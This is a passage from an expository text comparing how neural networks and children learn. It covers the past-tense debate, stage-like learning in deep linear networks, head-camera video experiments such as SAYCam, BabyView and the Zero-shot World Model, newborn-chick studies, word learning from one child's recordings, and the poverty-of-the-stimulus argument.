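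The best-known argument about stages concerns the English past tense. Many children first say "went", later sometimes say "goed", and then return to "went". The traditional explanation was that they memorise a few verbs, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely, and then learn the exceptions. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network that had no explicit rule to turn the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense. They began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network's accuracy on irregular verbs fell and then recovered, as children's does, and it made errors like "goed" in between.

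In a detailed 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the dip came from the sudden increase in regular verbs, and that parents' speech has no similar increase. The network got about a third of new regular verbs wrong, sometimes bizarrely, producing "membled" for "mailed". Its only input was a verb's sound, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the debate in 2018 by training a modern recurrent network on about 4,000 verbs from the start. It got about 99% of new regular verbs right, so poor accuracy is no longer a good objection. During training, some irregular verbs switched back and forth between correct and "-ed" forms, but there was no single overall dip in accuracy. This pattern may be closer to that of children, who typically regularise only a few percent of their irregular past tenses and often use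 both forms in the same period.

Kirov and Cotterell also reported that the network's preferred past-tense forms for nonsense verbs resembled people's. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that these preferences varied a lot from run to run. On average, they fitted people's judgements less well than an older rule-based model did. So networks can learn the past tense without an explicit rule, but it is still uncertain whether they learn it as people do.

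### Why broad distinctions come first

Children tend to distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish similar animals from one another, and networks often learn in the same order. In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained why this happens in a simple kind of network, the deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but whose units leave out the nonlinear function. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently, and the equations that describe its learning can be solved exactly.

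Suppose the network learns the properties of three animal species and three plant species. The animals share five properties, the plants share five others, and each species has one property of its own. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table of species and properties into independent distinctions and gives each a strength s. The animal–plant distinction has s² = 1 + 3 × 5 = 16, so s = 4. Distinctions between species within each group have s = 1.

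For each distinction, let b be the weight into the hidden layer and c the weight out of it. The network has learned a = bc so far, and training should bring a up to s. The error is ½(s − bc)², and gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

τ db/dt = c(s − bc)  and  τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

The constant τ sets the time scale and is larger when the training steps are smaller. If b and c start out equal, they stay equal, and their product changes at the rate

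τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is tiny, and slow at the end because little is left to learn. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A distinction is half learned when a = s/2, which happens at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, the network half learns the animal–plant distinction at about 1.04τ and the distinctions between species within each group at about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the distinctions between species are less than 1% learned.

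The network also learns the broad distinction suddenly. The distinction takes about 0.76τ to reach 10% of its full strength, and only another 0.55τ to reach 90%. In a network with no hidden layer, learning follows τ da/dt = s − a, so a distinction starting near zero is half learned at about 0.69τ whatever its strength, and there are no separate stages. In this theory, the stages come from the combination of depth and structured data.

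The theory also explains some temporary mistakes. If the canary is the only one of the three animals that can fly, a network that has learned only the broad distinction gives all three a score of about one-third for flying. The error disappears as the network learns finer distinctions. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who think that worms have bones.

### Comparing the order directly

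Infants also learn about blocks in stages. According to studies by Renée Baillargeon, 3-month-olds expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all. At around 5 months they expect it to stay up only if it rests on top, at 6.5 months they consider how much of it overlaps the block below, and at 12.5 months they also consider the block's shape.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2022) reported that a video-prediction network followed children's developmental path as it trained. The same researchers came to the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023). They trained a recurrent network on simulated videos of two blocks and compared its prediction errors for possible and impossible outcomes. The network learned three of the four rules, but all three at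 about the same rate. It did second best on the rule about shape, which infants learn last. Larger-capacity versions did not acquire the rules in children's order either.

The evidence from language is also mixed. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) compared GPT-2 language models during training with 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order, and some of their stages matched the children's. But even the skills the models mastered last began improving from the first steps of training, so the stages overlapped heavily. The Zero-shot World Model, a network trained on children's head-camera video, also gains its abilities in stages.

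### Does it help to start with immature senses?

If the order of learning matters, a network might learn better when its early experience is as limited as an infant's. In 1993 Elman found that an RNN failed to learn sentences with nested clauses when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when it was trained on simple sentences first and more complex ones were added gradually. It also succeeded on the full range when Elman limited its memory to three or four words at first and slowly extended it. He called this "the importance of starting small" and suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language.

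Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage in 1999. Their networks learned at least as well from the full language, and starting with simple sentences did more harm as the sentences became more realistic. They thought Elman's networks had failed because their initial weights were too close to zero. Smaller initial weights do slow learning, at least in linear networks. In Saxe's formula, reducing a₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time needed to half learn a distinction of strength 1, from 3.45τ to 6.91τ.

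The case for starting small is stronger in vision. Cusack and colleagues mention a proposal that newborns' short-sightedness directs early learning towards the coarse features that matter for recognising faces. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained a CNN on blurred faces and then on sharp ones. It recognised faces over a wider range of blur than a CNN trained only on sharp faces, and its first-layer detectors covered larger areas of the image. But when Hojin Jang and Frank Tong tried the same sequence with objects in 2021, the networks lost their tolerance of blur once training moved to sharp images.

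Marin Vogelsang and colleagues reported in 2024 on children in India who were born with dense cataracts and gained sight through surgery years later. By then their eyes could see colour much better than a newborn's can. They recognised colour pictures well but had unusual difficulty when the colour was removed. Networks trained on colour images from the start had the same weakness, but networks trained first on grey images and then on colour did not.

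Zejin Lu and colleagues combined several of these changes in 2025. Their networks began with a newborn's visual sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour, and all three improved during training at roughly the human rate. After training, they relied on shape much more than ordinary networks did and coped better with distorted images. Starting with immature senses therefore seems to help networks process images more as people do, although it doesn't help with every task.

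### Many ways to produce the same stages

The main objection to using stages as evidence is that very different learning processes can produce the same stages. In Saxe's theory, the strength s of a distinction depends only on the data, so any process that learns the strongest patterns first will learn them in the same order, even if it doesn't use gradient descent or a neural network. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum described a statistical model that searches for the best way to organise a set of animals. It sorted the animals into simple groups when it had few features, and built an increasingly detailed tree when it had more. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues mention another model that learned about blocks in the same order as children, but it was given information about which arrangements were stable, which infants don't get.

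Some stages may come from the growth of the brain rather than from learning, and a standard network has no timetable for growth. In 2012 Marcela Peña, Janet Werker and Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz studied infants born about three months early, who had heard clear speech for longer than other infants of the same age since conception. If exposure alone caused perceptual narrowing, it should have happened earlier in these infants, but it followed their age since conception.

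A defender of the analogy can reply that the order of stages is only the easiest thing to compare. Networks and infants can also be compared on how fast each ability arrives, what mistakes come before it and what happens if the learner's experience changes, and far fewer learning processes would match infants on all of these. The best example is the children who gained sight late. They had abnormal early visual experience and developed the same weakness as networks trained without the early grey phase. The match is not conclusive, because the children also missed years of sight, which may have affected their vision in other ways. But the comparison tests whether early experience affects children and networks similarly, which a shared order of stages cannot do.

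## Networks trained on what a child sees

Head-camera recordings can give a network an infant's visual data, including how the view changes when the child crawls, turns or leans in for a closer look. If the network learns by predicting hidden parts of the video, it also uses a learning signal that an infant could use.

### SAYCam and BabyView

Most of these experiments use one of two collections. SAYCam follows three children, known as S, A and Y, from about 6 months old to between 2 and 3 years old. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) counts 194 hours of video from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y, for a total of 472 hours. Each child wore a camera for about two hours a week. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the organisers encouraged families to record one of those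 hours at a fixed time and the other at a random time. The frames are small, and many are blurred or dark.

BabyView is newer and larger than SAYCam, and *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest collection of its kind. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used a release with 868 hours of video from 34 children. Most of it comes from children between 5 months and 3 years old, and about 100 hours come from older children at a preschool. The BabyView camera has a taller field of view than SAYCam's and records clearer sound (*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, 2025), which makes the recordings more useful for research on word learning.

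Both collections are tiny compared with a childhood. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, all of SAYCam amounts to about 40 days. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount of experience would be roughly a hundred times larger. A network that fails after training on these recordings might only have needed more of them, so a failure is less informative than a success.

### Recognising objects

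*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) reported an early experiment with SAYCam, in which a network trained on one child's raw video could be used to sort frames accurately into categories from that child's surroundings. Orhan and Lake then used a wider set of tests and compared the results with those of networks trained on curated photographs. Their best method, DINO, needs no labels and trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops.

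After this training, Orhan and Lake froze the network's weights and tested it on nine tasks, such as naming objects, naming places and marking which pixels belong to an object. For most of the tasks, they added a single layer and trained it with labelled examples. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the score of the same network trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score |
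|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| All of SAYCam | 70.2 |
| Child S only | 69.7 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A only | 66.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| Child Y only | 64.5 |
| No training | 18.6 |

Orhan and Lake sampled the video at five frames a second, which gave about 3.5 million frames from S's recordings. Training on these frames was about as useful as training on 128,000 photographs from ImageNet. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and a child sees the same few rooms again and again, so most frames add little new information.

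The average scores have standard errors of around 7 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Networks trained on video from adults did about as well, so the scores are no evidence that a child's viewpoint is especially good for learning to recognise objects. This does not contradict the Dublin group's finding that a network trained on a child's recordings better matched infants' brains, because a viewpoint could make a network's representations more infant-like without making the network better at recognising objects.

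The networks trained on SAYCam also relied more on the background than the one trained on ImageNet did. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, which suggests that a network has to see objects against many backgrounds before it can tell the two apart. In another experiment, Orhan and Lake trained a network on S's video to fill in the missing lower half of a picture. It usually continued the colour, texture and rough outline of an object, but it could not produce convincing legs for a dog.

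In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues compared the brain with networks trained on children's head-camera video. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for related images and different outputs for unrelated ones. The networks predicted activity in several areas of the ventral visual system with high accuracy, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024). This result removed one objection to networks as models of infant vision, that they needed labelled photographs to become brain-like.

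Most of Orhan and Lake's tests still required labels for the extra layer. An infant can follow a moving toy or pick it out from the carpet without first studying thousands of labeled examples.

### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

Aw and colleagues designed the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) to work without labelled examples. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without training or examples for it. The network learns only to predict video, and the researchers then get answers about motion, depth and objects by changing its input and observing how the prediction changes.

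Each training example is a pair of frames, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The program divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole of the first frame, f₁, and about 102 randomly chosen patches of the second frame, f₂, which is 10% of it. From these it predicts the whole second frame:

f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

Here Ψ is a transformer network and f̂₂ is its prediction. Gradient descent reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels.

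The main idea is to show the network much more of the first frame than of the second. It sees only a tenth of the second frame, which is far too little to show what everything looks like, so it has to get colours and textures from the first. It has to get the movement from the few visible patches of the second frame, because the first does not show how anything is about to move. Those few patches therefore come to control the motion in the predicted scene.

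Aw and colleagues checked this by measuring the prediction error on patches that the network never received. Revealing 1% of the second frame, or ten patches, reduced the error by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

### Finding an object by moving part of it

Whenever the researchers use the trained network, they change the input slightly, compare the new prediction with the original, and combine the differences into an answer.

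The simplest task is tracking motion. To find where a point in the first frame has gone, the researchers add a small white dot at that point and run the network with and without the dot. The two predictions of the second frame differ most at the point's new position. To judge depth, they do the same with a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras, which stand in for two eyes. Near points shift more between the two images than distant ones.

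Segmentation means finding all the pixels that belong to one object, such as a mug on a table. It builds on the motion procedure.

1. **Perturb.** The researchers take a patch from the mug and place it 25 to 35 pixels away in an otherwise hidden second frame. They also reveal the corners of the picture in their original positions, which indicates that the camera has not moved. The network then predicts the rest of the frame. In its training videos, parts of the same object usually moved together, so it predicts a scene in which the whole mug has shifted and the table has stayed put.
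2. **Compare.** They use the white-dot procedure to measure how far each point has moved between the original picture and the predicted one.
3. **Aggregate.** They mark every pixel that moved more than a set amount. They repeat the procedure for eight directions and combine the results into one outline.

Without the fixed corners, the network could treat the displaced patch as a sign that the camera had turned, and shift the whole scene. A person can tell movement in the scene from a turn of the head because the brain also has information about the head's movements.

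The researchers built a substantial idea about objects into the procedure, which is that an object's parts move together. They did not tell the network what a mug is, or that the world contains objects. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given infants similar innate procedures, which draw on knowledge gained from experience.

### What the network learned from children's video

Aw and colleagues trained one ZWM on BabyView and another on about 7,000 hours of more varied video. They also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView. Like the earlier V-JEPA, it predicts descriptions instead of pixels. The table shows the results for the smaller of two ZWM sizes and for the best specialised network they tested under similar conditions.

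| Ability | ZWM, BabyView | ZWM, varied video | V-JEPA 2, BabyView | Best specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (points located) | 61.6% | 71.3% | 21.5% | 62.5% |
| Depth (pairs ordered correctly) | 94.2% | 98.1% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Segmentation (overlap) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Short-term physics | 94% | 98% | 37% | not tested |

The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the area they cover together. If an object fills 1,000 pixels and a network marks 800, of which 600 are right, the score is 600 / (1,000 + 800 − 600) = 0.5. A score of 0.50 is useful but far from perfect. The specialised network that scored 0.62 had learned from a huge number of outlines drawn by people.

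Aw and colleagues made the physics test themselves, using 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. In some, the hand pushes one object into another. In others, it removes a support or moves the bottom object of a stack. The network receives the first frame, the hand's new position and some fixed background patches, and must predict where everything else goes. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the first frame. This criterion is fairly lenient, because a blurred or slightly misplaced object can still pass. On a stricter measure of predicted motion, the larger ZWM was 98% accurate when a single object moved as a whole but only about 84% accurate in the scenes with supports.

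In a harder test, Aw and colleagues next trained a ZWM on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on all 34 children, so seeing many different homes was evidently not essential.

They also trained a network on the same child's video in a single pass, in order of the child's age. Engineers usually shuffle their data because a network that learns one thing after another tends to forget what it learned earlier. They shuffled ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day, as a rough stand-in for the way memories might consolidate after an event or overnight. All three versions did about as well as the network trained on fully shuffled data, so a network can learn these basic visual abilities from experience in its natural order. The statistics of motion and depth change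 little as a child grows, which makes this an easier case of continual learning than learning new facts or skills without losing old ones.

The network acquired its abilities at different points in training. Aw and colleagues measured how much of the training each ability took to reach 80% of its total improvement. Depth took 4.6%, short-term physics 8.7% and motion 17.4%, while segmentation took about 70% and was still improving at the end. The order depends partly on the threshold, since motion comes before physics at 50%. It also depends on how hard each test is. Aw and colleagues offer the timings as predictions about children, but nobody has yet given children and the network matching tests.

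### How much the learning objective mattered

To find out why ZWM worked, Aw and colleagues changed which patches they hid and kept the network and the video the same. The standard version hides none of the first frame and 90% of the second. One alternative hides 45% of each, so the network gets the same total amount of information. The other hides 90% of each.

| Hidden part of each frame | Motion | Depth | Segmentation |
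|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 90% and 90% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 45% and 45% | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.21 |

If more than half of each frame is visible, a network can often fill a gap from the patches around it, so it has less need to match parts of one frame to parts of the other. The tests of motion and depth depend on this matching. A seemingly small change in the prediction task therefore greatly changed what the network learned from the same child-scale video.

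The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less direct because that network has no equivalent of the white dot. Aw and colleagues instead looked for the patch in the second frame whose internal description was most similar to that of the starting patch. When they used this method on ZWM too, its motion score fell from 61.6% to 52.6%, still far above V-JEPA 2's 21.5%. The difference in method therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. Some of the gap may come from V-JEPA 2's larger patches, which make it harder to locate a point precisely.

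The physics test provides better evidence that V-JEPA 2 needs different training data. V-JEPA 2 scored 37% when trained on BabyView and 96% when trained on its usual, much larger collection of video, a difference of 59 percentage points. ZWM scored only 4 points lower when trained on BabyView than when trained on varied video. The two models' scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers had to score V-JEPA 2 by comparing descriptions instead of pixels, but both of V-JEPA 2's scores used the same measure.

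V-JEPA 2 had still learned a good deal from the children's video. With a readout trained on labelled examples, it chose the correct category from ImageNet's thousand about 53% of the time. Its supporters could fairly object that its designers meant it to be used with such readouts, and that Aw and colleagues trained it with default settings that might not suit a small video dataset.

The choice of objective made much less difference to segmentation. A newer version of DINO, trained on BabyView, scored 0.48 with images the same size as ZWM's and 0.52 with images that had four times as many pixels. It learned from single pictures, so its training did not particularly encourage it to represent motion. Several kinds of training can evidently teach a network to separate objects from their surroundings, at least modestly well.

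### Impossible events

ZWM's physics test covers a single step. Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, because their network takes in only two frames and has no memory beyond them. Their preliminary trial with 12 scenes suggested that ZWM predicts different outcomes when a heavy object hits a light one than when a light one hits a heavy one, but they did not measure this systematically.

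V-JEPA is more relevant here because it processes clips of a few seconds. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* tested it on pairs of possible and impossible videos. In one impossible video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA's prediction error identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on a second benchmark and 62% on a third, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did well on object permanence but no better than untrained networks on collisions or on the rule that solid objects cannot pass through each other.

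A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorial videos, about as much video as Aw and colleagues had from one child, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property the researchers examined. But a version trained only on short clips of people moving things, such as throwing or uncovering an object, performed almost at chance.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, a harder benchmark with moving cameras, realistic shadows and objects that block one another naturally. The network scored 50%, the same as guessing, while people score 96%.

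The other networks hardly did better. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. The V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and a network trained on SAYCam to fill in missing pixels scored 53%. Because all the networks scored close to chance, the test cannot show whether a child's video is better or worse for training than other video. Testing the SAYCam network on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA succeeded after training on tutorials, would be more informative.

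Su and colleagues suspect that video alone may not be enough. An infant knows when its view has changed because it turned its head, and it can push an object to find out what happens. SAYCam doesn't record the child's movements, but BabyView records the camera's motion, so researchers could use it to test part of this idea.

The results also conflict on what a network should predict. In the V-JEPA study, networks that predicted pixels did barely better than untrained ones, and the researchers concluded that predicting an abstract description was the key. But ZWM, which predicts pixels, learned more than V-JEPA 2 did from the same children's video. The tests were different, so both findings may be right. Predicting an abstract description may help a network track an object over several seconds, while predicting pixels may give it more detail about where things go in the next half-second.

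### Newborn chicks with a single object

Head cameras miss most of a child's life, and neither collection has footage from birth. Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, avoided both problems by studying chicks, which can walk and look around on their first day. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a box with screens on two walls. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees.

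In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, often from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar one. Chicks grow attached to the first thing they see and stay near it, so a trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time by the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from all 11 new ranges of angles, even when changing the angle altered the image more than changing the object would have.

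Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the box in a video game engine. A simulated chick moved around in it and collected 80,000 small images, or a little over two hours of video at ten frames a second. They trained transformers on these images with an objective that uses time as the teacher. It treats frames within 300 milliseconds of each other as views of the same thing:

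loss = −ln [(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ)]

s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the network's output for one frame is to its outputs for the next two frames. The sum in the denominator covers all the other frames in the batch, including those two, and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose a batch has only two further frames, both unrelated. If the next two frames each have a similarity of 0.8 and the unrelated ones 0.1, the loss is about 0.22. If all four have a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the network's outputs for successive views of the object similar and keeps them distinct from its outputs for everything else in the box.

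The transformers recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks, or better. CNNs trained with the same kind of objective scored about 7 percentage points higher than the transformers, perhaps because their design already suits images. Untrained networks did worst.

This is a good answer to the claim that networks always need far more data than animals. Pandey, Wood and Wood estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, if its visual system learns ten times a second and it sleeps half the time. A week would come to about 3 million. The networks were trained on 80,000 images 100 times each, or 8 million presentations, so the two amounts are at least comparable.

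The match between the networks and the chicks has limits. In the main tests, the researchers trained a readout on labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and chose which object to approach, though a version without labels also did better than chance. The networks learned passively from images in a fixed order, and the experiment covered only two objects. A similar result also doesn't show that the chicks began with as little structure as the networks did.

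A 2024 follow-up makes coincidence less likely. Pandey and colleagues compared networks trained with several self-supervised objectives. Networks trained without a time-based objective could also learn to recognise the object, but those trained with one also did well and badly on the same viewing angles as the chicks.

### What child-scale video can and cannot explain

The experiments show that a few hundred hours of video from a child's viewpoint are enough for networks to learn useful object recognition and to judge motion, depth from two views, the outlines of objects and the immediate effects of a push. No experiment has yet shown that such video is enough for them to learn object permanence or to reason about events that last more than a moment.

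However, SAYCam begins at about 6 months and BabyView at about 5, when infants can already judge depth with two eyes. In the drawbridge experiment, 5-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, and the Dublin group found visual categories in the brains of 2-month-olds. So the networks learned from video of children who already had many of the abilities in question, and whose attention had shaped what the camera filmed. A defender of this approach can reply that a younger infant's surroundings contain the same kinds of objects and motion, and that chicks and networks both managed with much less. Recordings from the first weeks of life would test that reply.

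The experiments also refine the second premise by showing that a child's data is not enough to give a network a child's abilities. Networks trained on the same children's video ended up with very different abilities, and they differed most on motion, depth and short-term physics, where the choice of objective mattered most. A network also needs a suitable learning signal, and in ZWM's case people found that signal and wrote the procedures for using what the network had learned.

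## Networks trained on what a child hears

An infant who hears "Get the ball!" has to work out which word goes with which part of the scene, and later has to learn how words combine into sentences. Researchers have trained networks on both problems. They used head-camera recordings for matching words to scenes, and about as many words as a child hears for learning how words combine.

### Linking words to pictures

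*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on word learning, which used 61 hours of SAYCam video from child S, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers. Another part has a list for each word and averages the lists for the words in an utterance to get a list for the whole utterance. Contrastive training makes the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if they occurred together and less similar if they did not.

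Suppose that three frames show a ball, a cat and a car, and that the child heard "get the ball", "hello, cat" and "into the car" at those moments. Early in training, the similarities might be:

| | "get the ball" | "hello, cat" | "into the car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball frame | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat frame | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Car frame | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The loss for the ball frame is much like the one in the chick experiment:

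loss = −ln [e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + e^(s₃/τ))]

Here s₁ is the frame's similarity to its own utterance, s₂ and s₃ are its similarities to the other two, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1 in this example. The fraction is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training changes the three similarities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. The procedure computes the loss the same way for the other two frames, then for each utterance against the three frames, and averages the six losses.

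A single pair cannot show that "ball" means the ball and not the carpet under it. But the carpet also appears while people talk about other things, and "get" occurs in many scenes without a ball. Over thousands of pairs, the word "ball" occurs most consistently with the ball. Psychologists call learning from this pattern cross-situational learning, and many doubt that it is enough. Some think children also need built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings.

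### What one child's recordings taught a network

Vong and colleagues tested the network much as psychologists test toddlers. They gave it a word and four frames from the child's videos, and it had to pick the frame that matched. The test covered 22 common words.

| Network | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Trained with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% |
| Trained on the real pairs, but with random weights for vision | 38.0% |
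| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |
| Classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |

The result with random pairs shows that the network learned from which words and pictures occurred together, not from either alone. CLIP did only slightly better despite its far larger training set. Labels helped more, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled frame is worth at least seven examples of ordinary speech.

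The network did well on words like "car" and "crib", which refer to things that look much the same each time. It did badly on "toy", which covers things that look very different. It also did badly on "hand", which the adults mostly said while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand. A toddler could presumably avoid this mistake by knowing something about hands or noticing what the speaker was pointing at.

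It also did poorly on unfamiliar pictures. When Vong and colleagues showed it 64 kinds of object on plain white backgrounds, it chose correctly 34.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 99.4% for CLIP. Some of the words for these objects had occurred only three times in its training data.

This is a success for simple associative learning, because the network had no built-in assumptions about what words mean. Its recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so a child has far more to learn from. But the network received typed transcripts with the word boundaries already marked, and it went through the same data hundreds of times. Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can begin to learn words without more sophisticated methods, though they do not rule out that children use those too.

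### Other children and other networks

One child's home might have been unusually easy to learn from. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used speech recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three SAYCam children and trained separate networks on each child's data. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A. Child A's parents often talked to each other about things not in view, which may explain the lower score.

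Replacing the simple averaging of words with a small transformer made little difference. Training on about 3.5 times as much speech from child S raised the score on the original 22 words only slightly, from 61.6% in the first experiment to 63.2%. A network trained only on videos that supplied no test frames still scored 57.1%, so it had not just memorised the scenes in the test.

### How often speech matches what the child sees

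Contrastive learning depends on people talking about what the child can see. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* used CLIP to estimate how often they do, comparing utterances with video frames from 19 children in the BabyView collection. To check CLIP's scores, 80 people tried to match utterances to frames, and they did better when CLIP's score was high.

Only 12.64% of utterances closely matched the view. "There's your green chair" was a close match, while talk of the cows the family would see in Ohio was not. The figure ranged from about 8% in some families to 16% in others. The overall figure may be somewhat too low, because people could match some utterances with views even when CLIP gave the pair a low score.

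In May 2026, Lin and colleagues, who created the EgoBabyVLM benchmark, reported a test of how much this matters. They trained the same kinds of network on four datasets of similar size, then tested them on words and simple grammar, where guessing would score 50%. The contrastive network scored 53.6% after training on BabyView, 56.1% after instructional videos and 66.5% after captioned photographs. A second type of network, which learns to write captions, scored 50.5% after training on BabyView.

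They then gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive network still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions wrong, and it fell to chance only when all of them were wrong. So mismatches alone do not prevent learning if the remaining pairs are good enough. Ordinary speech may offer fewer good pairs than that, and each pair may contain less information, since the average utterance in BabyView has five words and the average caption has ten.

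The near-failure on BabyView and the earlier success with child S came from very different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Vong and colleagues tested common words with images from a home that was in the network's training data. Lin and colleagues tested both common and rare words with realistic and cartoon pictures from elsewhere. The network trained on child S had also done poorly on unfamiliar pictures. Both results suggest that these networks learn what words go with in one child's surroundings much better than what the words mean in general.

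Infants evidently learn more than networks do from the same kind of experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that networks may need to connect speech with events just before or after it, follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, and learn from the effects of actions.

### Learning words in a single pass

Some of these networks replay a year of a child's life 400 times in random order, which a child cannot do. Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this difference invalidates conclusions about children drawn from the networks. In response, Jiang, Yang and colleagues trained networks on child S's recordings once, in chronological order (*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, 2026).

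The BabyCL method divides the video into events of about three minutes and stores past events and utterances. At each step it trains the network on a mixture of recent and older material. It also learns from video without speech, by making the network's representations of frames from the same event more similar. The table shows the scores on the test with 22 words.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
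| Shuffled data, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| One pass in order, nothing stored | 27.5% |
| One pass in order, with simple replay | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |

Without a store of past experience, the network learned almost nothing. BabyCL recovered about half of the loss. Its improvement over simple replay did not come just from extra training, since simple replay made as many weight updates. But BabyCL's stores could hold up to 60% of the video. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the video stores to 12%, BabyCL's best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a point above the best score for simple replay.

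The Zero-shot World Model learned about motion and depth equally well whether or not one child's video was kept in its original order. Words may be harder to learn from video in order because motion and depth are present in almost every scene, while a particular word may come up only occasionally.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Nouns are only a small part of language, and the main dispute about what children can learn from experience concerns grammar. The nativist side relies on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky has defended since the 1960s. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in roughly these steps:

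1. To learn a language, a child has to find the correct rules among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and it does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably find the correct rules anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same input.
5. So children must have inborn biases that are specific to language.

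Yes-or-no questions are the standard example. A child who hears "The dog can swim" and "Can the dog swim?" could conclude that you form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, but both rules give the same result here. They differ for "The boy who is smiling can swim". The correct question is "Can the boy who is smiling swim?", while the simpler rule produces "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" By one count, sentences that could distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yet children older than about four and a half consistently use the correct rule.

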